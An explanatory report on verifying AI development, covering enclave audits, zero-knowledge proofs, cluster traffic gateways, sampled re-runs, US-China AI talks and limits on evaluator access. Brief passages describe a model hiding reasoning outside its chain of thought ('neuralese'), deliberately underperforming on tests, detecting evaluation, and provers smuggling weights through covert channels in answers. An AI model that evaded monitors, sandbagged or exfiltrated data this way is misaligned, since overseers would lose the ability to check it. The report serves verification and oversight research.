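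According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat a well-built enclave. But enclaves are difficult to build well. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that it found 28 problems in an enclave system for processing private messages, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

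### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system of this kind to find out what it would cost (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). They loaded an enclave on Amazon's cloud service with a test program, test questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had little memory and could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models. The researchers therefore stored each of the model's weights in about four bits, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate.

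The researchers ran a compressed model inside an enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, XSum tests summarising news articles, and ToxicChat contains messages that may provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the same model without an enclave and an uncompressed model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
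|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost came from doing without a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times, but by the same prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

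The enclave did not noticeably change the scores. With 500 questions and about half the answers correct, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the three results for the compressed model are consistent with one another. The uncompressed model did better, which matters if a developer has a compressed model audited and sells the full one. The prototype can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but it cannot prove that the two behave alike.

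Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users must trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Someone who can send a model enough prompts may be able to reconstruct part of it from the answers, even if the enclave protects the weights. They expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one.

### Two pilots with AI developers

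In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, had already run a test in an enclave that included a GPU, NVIDIA's H100. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret weights and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

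The partners wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither could fully see. Each organisation first supplied fake material in the same format as its real material. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, and both organisations reviewed and approved the program before the real material went into the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud service.

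The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Because the test used only GPT-2 and five rows of data, it provides little evidence about the overhead of testing a large model. The partners instead cited a slowdown of less than 5% from a GPU enclave. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to Anthropic for its own models.

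OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed its central goal because neither side had a real secret to protect. A second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, involved real secrets. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

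The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores for either test, and its figure for the slowdown, again less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA, not from a measurement during the pilot.

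The setup fell short of the ideal in three ways, all of which the participants disclosed. Part of Google's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

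Google therefore developed the model, provided the cloud and took part in the verification, although the enclave was meant to keep the questions from Google. This is weaker than the 2024 arrangement, in which Microsoft owned the machine but had no model or questions in the test. There is no reason to think Google looked at the questions, and doing so would have been much harder than reading them from an ordinary log. But an evaluator who distrusted Google would want to move the enclave to another company's cloud and check the report herself.

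NIST, the US federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

### What a signed result establishes

If the hardware and software work as intended, the signed result proves that a particular program ran on a particular model and gave a particular output. A developer might want readers to conclude much more:

| Claim | Does the signed result establish it? | Further evidence needed |
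|---|---|---|
| This test ran on this model and gave this score | Yes | None, if the enclave is sound |
| Customers use the same model | No | The same hash from the service that customers use |
| The developer did not test other versions and hide the results | No | A complete public record of test runs |
| No other copy of the model exists | No | A record of what all the developer's machines are doing |
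| A high score means the model is safe | No | Expert judgement of the test |

Schnabl and colleagues have a method for verifying the second claim. The service for customers also runs in an enclave, which compares the model's hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ. Each reply comes with a signature that ties it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A customer who received a dangerous reply could show a regulator that it came from an audited model and that the audit had missed something. This works only if the developer serves customers from enclaves, and it would not cover the copies used by the developer's own staff.

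A developer can also mislead readers by selectively publishing genuine results. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Suppose 27 versions were equally good and each answered 500 questions, with a true success rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4.5 percentage points too high on average, by luck alone. An enclave could still correctly sign that score. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish every result in a public log, but whoever hosts the enclave can turn it off, so an unwelcome result might never be logged.

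An enclave doesn't ensure that the test is good. A model may still detect that it is being tested, and secrecy may make a bad test harder to spot because outside experts can't read the questions. Evaluators could reduce the secrecy problem by publishing questions once they stop using them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that made it. Cryptographers can avoid relying on the chip by adapting the zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the marbles and the warhead test, to a model's calculations.

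The developer publishes a commitment, a short number that fixes the weights without revealing them. To prove that a particular answer came from those weights, the developer writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the weights, usually in far less time than it would take to run the model.

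She can do this because of a property of polynomials. The proof system turns the equations into polynomials in such a way that two of them are identical if the calculation is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of p possible points at random, a false claim will pass with probability of at most

d / p

Two different polynomials of degree one billion have at most a 10⁻⁶⁷ chance of agreeing at a point picked at random from 10⁷⁶ possible points, a typical number for cryptographic proof systems. The developer can run the calculation on any machine, including one the verifier has never seen.

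Producing the proof is slow, however. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Trask and colleagues say frontier models are growing beyond a trillion parameters. If proving time rose in proportion to model size, one run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove, and a long answer requires many runs. Newer systems may well be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with an enclave.

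Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still, because training repeats a similar calculation many times. Another system from 2024, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes cryptographic proof of training as still requiring research and development. It notes that an early proponent of such proofs considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and proposed checking training records on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

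Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only the developer's privacy. The developer sees the evaluator's questions because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted questions, but they add a lot more computation. For now, the proofs are most useful for small models, or for short claims about a large model when the evaluator has nothing to hide.

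### From one chip to many

Each of the two GPU pilots used a single chip. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so even eight of them could not hold the model. Training takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) lists a protected mode for eight chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU enclaves did not yet support work on more than one chip, but that claim, which he took from an earlier proposal, was already out of date. The Hopper mode does not encrypt the data that passes between the chips, according to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Anyone able to tap those connections could read the data.

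The next generation, Blackwell, removes this weakness. NVIDIA describes enclaves of up to eight B200 or B300 chips with encrypted connections, and its own benchmarks show a protected model running at up to 98% of normal speed. In August 2025 the release notes listed only a single-chip mode for the B200, but a user on the forum has since reported working eight-chip systems. These developments suggest that the Cambridge prototype's overhead came from its hardware and not from enclaves in general.

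Support for larger systems is newer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin generation as a supported platform. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells enclave services, lists a Rubin rack with 72 chips. It also lists a mode for existing Blackwell racks in which customers have to build and secure all the software themselves, down to the host machine's operating system, which would give a verifier much more to inspect.

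An evaluator could therefore plausibly test a very large model in an enclave today, though neither pilot has done so. An enclave around a full training run remains a goal. The 2026 pilot's participants name clusters of many machines as their next step. The partners in the 2024 pilot warned that such clusters bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model even if nobody could read them.

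### Who holds the chip, and who made it

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on secure processors, so a prover that keeps the chip in its own building may be able to extract secrets from it or forge its reports. How much this matters depends on the prover. Suppose the verifier again puts the chance of a violation at 20%, and suppose that an honest prover always produces a valid report while a dishonest one manages to forge it with probability q. After a valid report,

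P(violation | valid report) = 0.20q / (0.20q + 0.80)

If q is 1%, the chance of a violation falls to about 0.25%, but if q is 50%, it is still about 11%. A developer that attacked its own chips would need rare skills and the silence of several employees, and it would risk a lawsuit if anyone talked. A q of 1% may therefore be reasonable for a developer, particularly if the chips are in another company's data centre. It may be too low for a major power, which has laboratories and time and does not have to fear a lawsuit. A major power would also gain more from one success, because a stolen key can sign any number of false reports until the manufacturer finds out and cancels the certificate.

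Between states, a chip's attestation is also weak evidence, whichever side presents it, because neither side can fully trust the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese verifier checking an American laboratory would have to trust certificates from companies that answer to the American government. If China were the prover, it would have to send its secrets through chips that it suspects of containing backdoors, and the United States would worry that a chip held in China for a year might have been tampered with.

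Britain and Norway handled a similar problem by designing their device together from simple parts that either could examine. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so inspectors could not expect to find a hidden change by taking a few chips apart. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Such hardware is years away. In a later paper, *Beyond Training*, he reviews 20 ways of governing AI models in use and finds none adequate when a highly capable state is running the model.

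Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes false evidence harder to produce but secrets easier to steal. If three brands each have an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance of forging all three reports is 0.1%, but the chance of stealing the weights, which requires breaking only one brand, is 27%. A state that worries more about espionage than about cheating would refuse this arrangement, and might prefer evidence that doesn't come from the prover's chips, such as recordings of network traffic that inspectors can check by re-running part of the work.

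## Checking how computing clusters are used

Two states that distrust each other's chips could still check each other's AI work. Each would declare its large data centres and let inspectors count the chips there. Devices on the network cables would record the data entering and leaving each cluster. The two sides would re-run a random sample of the declared work on equipment that both accept, to check whether the declarations were accurate. Meanwhile, each would look for sites that the other had not declared.

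*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as the prover claims and followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. The working paper, which the research organisation RAND published before peer review, draws on interviews with 18 experts. It covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which spares universities and small companies from inspection but leaves small clusters unwatched.

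### Declaring sites and counting chips

A declaration would give the location of each data centre and the number and type of its chips. Inspectors could count the racks and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the declared list, under managed access rules that let the host cover everything else. They would need to record serial numbers or visit several sites on the same day. Otherwise, a host that had moved 5,000 chips to a secret building could hide the gap by showing the same chips at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday.

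The declaration also has to include rented computing, because a list of the buildings on a country's own territory would miss work done in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent time.

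Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out roughly how much computing it could have done:

C = N × r × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, r is the top speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. The jobs in the prover's log should add up to about this total, and a large shortfall would mean that the cluster also did something else.

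The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of u. If the inspectors know only that u lies between 35% and 45%, a prover that achieves 45% can declare enough work to account for 35% and hide the rest. The hidden work would be 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a fifth of the cluster's total. Power meters could narrow the range, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. Baker and colleagues list the required modelling and the design of suitable sensors among the unsolved problems.

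### Recording what enters and leaves

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a Secure Gateway Device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Data usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The device would sit between that gateway and the internal network that distributes the data to the chips. Outgoing data would pass through the device before reaching the gateway.

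The device treats each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender can choose freely, because the prover could hide a message there.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the prover can't signal through the gaps between packets.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, usually for a group of packets at a time, and sends the verifier only the hash. The prover stores the contents.
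4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to her.

Because the verifier already holds the hashes, the prover can't rewrite its records after the fact.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, because each can watch the device through optical splitters, passive components that copy whatever travels down a fibre by dividing the beam of light. The prover gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The verifier can check that the prover has not tampered with the hashes on the way. The random numbers for the headers come from a digital coin flip, in which each side's machine commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result. Each side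 can bring its own equipment and watch the other's, whereas Britain and Norway had to agree on every part of their information barrier.

Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues have tested a Python simulation of it, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built header-scrubbing equipment that works at 100 gigabits a second, and the remaining parts are on sale, which makes the gap less discouraging. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

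A more serious problem is that a prover could hide information in a model's answers. Tiny rounding differences between chips mean that the same model may answer the same question slightly differently when someone re-runs it. If the verifier tolerates these differences, the prover can use them to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry

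200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte model would take about 2.3 days to send out of the building. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. A prover that faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

The best remedy is to make the answers exactly reproducible, so that the verifier needn't tolerate any differences. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for this with its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. The verifier would also need detailed records of how the prover grouped its requests and configured its machines.

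Even a perfect gateway would only make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the cluster. It would not detect the work, and some valuable results are very short, such as a single yes to a military question that a secret simulation was run to settle. Taps on the cables between the chips could help to detect the work, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe these separately. Inspectors would also have to make sure that data had no other way out of the building, because researchers have sent data out of isolated computers by radio emissions, power lines and heat.

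### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier now has a log of jobs and can tell whether anyone has altered it. To check whether the log is true, she has part of the work rerun and compares the results. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on small trusted clusters that both sides physically guard. Cankaya and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to use the same type of machine as the prover and put network taps around it, so that a chip with a backdoor cannot send anything out. The other is to imitate the chip's arithmetic in software on a different machine, which avoids using the suspect chip.

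Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier takes a random sample, much as an evaluator would when reading a developer's internal sessions. If a share f of the logged jobs breaks the rules, k re-runs catch at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of jobs that break the rules | 100 re-runs | 300 re-runs | 3,200 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
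| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so three hundred re-runs are as informative about a log of ten million jobs as about a log of 100,000. Sampling therefore stays practical as clusters grow.

Sampling every job with equal probability works badly, however, if the violation is one large job among many small ones. A secret training run might take up a fifth of a cluster for three months and be a single entry in a log of a million. The verifier can solve this by making each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. Each draw then has a 20% chance of landing on the secret run, and 14 draws have a 96% chance of finding it.

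She wouldn't have to repeat the whole run, because developers regularly save checkpoints and she can re-run individual segments between them. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the prover has falsified 5% of them. Re-running 60 segments would have about a 95% chance of revealing the deception and would use 6% of the original computation. If the run used 10,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 600 could in principle do this in the time the original run took.

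These figures hold only if the log is complete and re-running a forbidden job always exposes it. If re-running a forbidden job exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching a 1% violator with 300 re-runs falls from 95% to 78%. If the prover also keeps half of its forbidden jobs out of the log, the chance falls to 53%. If it keeps all of them out, the chance is zero, however many jobs the verifier re-runs.

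The other steps reduce the first problem. Work that sends or receives data leaves hashes at the gateway, and work that doesn't still uses chips and electricity, so inspectors can compare that use with the declared total. Re-runs that fail to expose a violation are harder to deal with. A successful re-run proves that a given program and data produce a given result, but a determined prover might design the program or data to look harmless. Baker and colleagues count tests for such decoys among the most important research still to be done. They add that a state could obey a technical rule, such as a limit on the computing used in training, and still build something dangerous.

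### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose that states combine six methods, which they call layers. They think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they did for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but not in a form rival states could trust | Untrusted manufacturers; states may have to replace insecure chips |
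| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | States could add them to existing clusters, but suitable taps and methods of analysis need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and trusted clusters re-run samples | States could add them to existing clusters, but sensors, enclosures and trusted clusters need development | Decoy programs and uncertain estimates |
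| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, confidential channel | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other purposes; one state can act alone | Hostile in nature; third parties can't easily check the findings |

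The layers that states could use soonest are therefore the ones whose effectiveness is least certain. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

Multiple layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, it would escape all three one time in eight. But a government that restricted a secret project to a few dozen trusted people would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together, and the chance of escape would be closer to one in two. In that case, adding a technical layer that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty would help more than adding another way of questioning staff.

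In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, place more weight on physical access to data centres. They accept that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but argue that inspections can often replace them, so a sufficiently alarmed government could start at once with cruder methods. They also consider network equipment that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together usually have to exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions, so a limit could obstruct training while still allowing chips to answer questions.

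*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances. The report's "digital perimeter", a boundary at which devices fingerprint a cluster's traffic, is a forerunner of the Secure Gateway Device.

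The three reports therefore agree on most of the methods, but Scher and Thiergart see a shortage mainly of political will, while Baker and colleagues see a shortage of tested equipment. Arranging inspections takes less time than developing new hardware, but inspections expose more of the host's secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a tap that discloses only hashes is attractive because it makes detection more likely while revealing little that the other side could exploit.

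### Hidden data centres

Network taps can't record traffic in an undeclared building. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden sites from their proposal, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust.

A hidden site can be dangerous without being very large. Five thousand of the chips described earlier, running at 40% of their top speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw about seven megawatts, similar to an ordinary factory. Analysts could see the building in satellite photographs without recognising what it was. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be far harder to disguise, because it would need 140 megawatts and a substation and cooling equipment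 to match.

Sales records could reveal missing chips if both countries bought them from the same few manufacturers. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that investigators are looking into the alleged smuggling of advanced chips to China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also says that China is ordering few of the American chips it may legally buy because it is developing its own, though he thinks its chip industry is many years behind. An American inspector would still need Chinese factory records as well as American sales records to estimate how many chips China had.

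A secret site also needs engineers, technicians and builders, any of whom might reveal it. The search for hidden data centres therefore relies more on people and intelligence agencies than the other steps do.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

No agreement between the United States and China yet requires any of this. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, which Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical,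 except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

The announcement did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. He says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss in November how to grade risks, which events to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

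Chinese laboratories disclose too little to fill the gap. DeepSeek and others release model weights and technical papers, so foreigners can test the finished models. But the weights contain no record of unreleased models, internal use or accidents, which an incident channel would cover.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The methods in this section would be of little use for monitoring it, because a record of a cluster's traffic can't show whether an officer thought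 about a recommendation before approving it, and inspectors would need access to command systems that no state is likely to open.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is uncertain whether it took place as planned. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of the topics that officials and Chinese media described beforehand involved inspecting data centres.

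The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

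The incident channel could nevertheless create a use for cluster records before any treaty does. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A phone call alone would not be enough, but a government could support its denial by pointing to hashes from before the intrusion and revealing the matching instructions to a few agreed experts. This would only work if the agents had run in a cluster with a gateway device, and the government might not want to reveal what else the agents had been doing.

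### Whether to build the tools now

Baker and colleagues argue that research funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the equipment will determine which verification options governments have when they want an agreement. Governments could come to want one suddenly. The researchers cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and relatively quick international cooperation. If an AI accident prompted similar cooperation before the equipment worked, negotiators would have to rely on promises, or on inspections so intrusive that one side might refuse them.

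Some of the tools would also be useful without a treaty. An embedded evaluator could use a gateway record to check whether a developer's list of internal sessions was complete. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used chips, it could allow more exports instead of blocking sales to whole countries.

Sceptics can reply that the tools would no longer be sufficient by the time they were ready, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement fell by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues propose to watch. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would soon have to visit universities and ordinary businesses. Running a finished model also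 takes fewer chips than training it, so a state that already had a dangerous model could use it on a small scale without anyone noticing.

How much hidden clusters matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. If each state mainly wants to be sure that the other isn't getting ahead, they matter less, because better methods that help a small hidden cluster also help larger ones. A secret site with 5,000 chips would still be far behind an open one with 500,000. If the purpose is to ensure that nobody ever builds a model able to design a certain weapon, it doesn't matter whether a rival has a larger cluster, and monitoring large data centres can only delay such a model. A delay of two or three years might still be valuable if developers used it to improve their safeguards.

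Building the tools also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, especially if the equipment that monitors chips can also switch them off. They recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

On balance, the case for paying for prototypes of the gateway device is strong. A demonstration would cost very little compared with AI data centres and would show within a year or so whether the design can handle real traffic and withstand expert attackers. Fitting such devices to every large cluster is much harder to justify at present, because nobody has closed the hidden channel in models' answers and the United States and China have not agreed on a rule for the devices to check.

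## Leaks, insiders and the narrowing of access

A gateway on a data centre's cables can record every file sent out over them, but people can also carry secrets out in their heads and on their phones. A developer that lets evaluators into its offices faces three kinds of leak. An evaluator might pass on what she has learned, an employee might tell an evaluator more than the rules allow, or a spy might use access meant for someone else. Developers respond to each risk with different restrictions, which make different claims harder to check.

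| How a secret escapes | What the developer restricts | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator passes it on | The most valuable designs, above all model architecture | Whether monitors can still read a model's reasoning |
| An employee tells an evaluator too much | Whom evaluators may talk to, and by what means | Problems that staff know about but that appear in no record the evaluator has requested |
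| A spy uses access meant for someone else | Offices, internal search tools and personal devices | How staff behave when they haven't prepared for a visit |

A restriction that stops one kind of leak may do nothing about another. A list of approved interviewees won't stop a spy who works at the lab, and an evaluator who has already seen a design can still leak it from memory, even if meetings are held in a locked room.

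### Why Anthropic withholds its architecture

A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, including how many layers it has and what passes between them. The weights of a frontier model may fill a thousand gigabytes, but an engineer could explain the main idea of a new architecture to someone at a rival company over lunch. Anthropic told its staff not to share architectures with METR because it considered the risk of a leak high, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also regards information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive. It won't publish all of that information, but it gives evaluators deep access, with architecture the only technical subject excluded, so they can judge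 the risks and report their conclusions.

The exclusion affects safety because monitors depend on a model's written chain of thought. A 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies called this text a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". The architecture determines how much of the reasoning has to appear there. In a conventional model, the calculation for each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, L. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. But suppose the designers let the calculation loop through the same layers R times before the model writes anything. The number of successive steps for each token is then

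L × R

With 100 layers and 50 loops, the model could take 5,000 steps between one readable token and the next, instead of 100.

Developers can also design a model to pass its internal numbers forward instead of words. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese". For example, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a list of 10,000 internal numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 160,000 bits. That is more than 9,000 times as much, in a form that people can't read. Even a conventional model may not write down everything that influences its answer, but a monitor that caught every suspicious sentence would be of little use if the model did its planning outside the text.

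METR could therefore rate Anthropic's monitors highly without knowing how much of a model's reasoning the monitors see. It can test for hidden reasoning indirectly, by forbidding a model to write anything down and finding the longest problem it can still solve. A sudden improvement from one model to the next would be a warning. But the test measures only what a model can do without writing, not how much hidden reasoning it does in ordinary use, and a model might deliberately do badly.

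Anthropic could also answer a narrower question, such as whether a new model can take more successive steps between tokens than its predecessor. A rival would learn very little from a yes or no. But METR would need to see some evidence for the answer, because Anthropic had to correct its first statement in 2025 about training pressure on the chain of thought.

Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends partly on how many people already know the secret. Suppose that each of n employees who know it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that each of six evaluators has a 1% chance because they also deal with competitors. The chance of a leak is

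1 − 0.999ⁿ × 0.99⁶

If 300 employees know the design, admitting the evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 26% to 30%. If only 30 know it, the chance rises from 3% to nearly 9%. On these invented numbers, Anthropic has good reason to worry about a design known to a few dozen people, and much less reason to worry about one that hundreds of engineers use every day. If only 30 employees know the design, Anthropic could keep the chance to about 4% by showing it to one evaluator instead of six.

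### How evaluators protect what they learn

Evaluators can make such an arrangement more acceptable by showing that they can keep secrets. In an account of its practices as of February 2026, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a single project's staff. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they usually avoid naming the developer too. Only the researchers evaluating the model can see its output.

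METR has new staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. It also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar event title that may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or a bet on a public forecasting site that may reveal what the bettor knows. Even truthfully denying access to a model is risky, because someone who hears this denial for every model but one can guess that METR has access to the last. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards.

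METR's technical controls include a list of the only programs that may run on its computers, and automatic escalation of any security alert not resolved within 12 hours. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor examined the design of its controls at a single point in time. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months.

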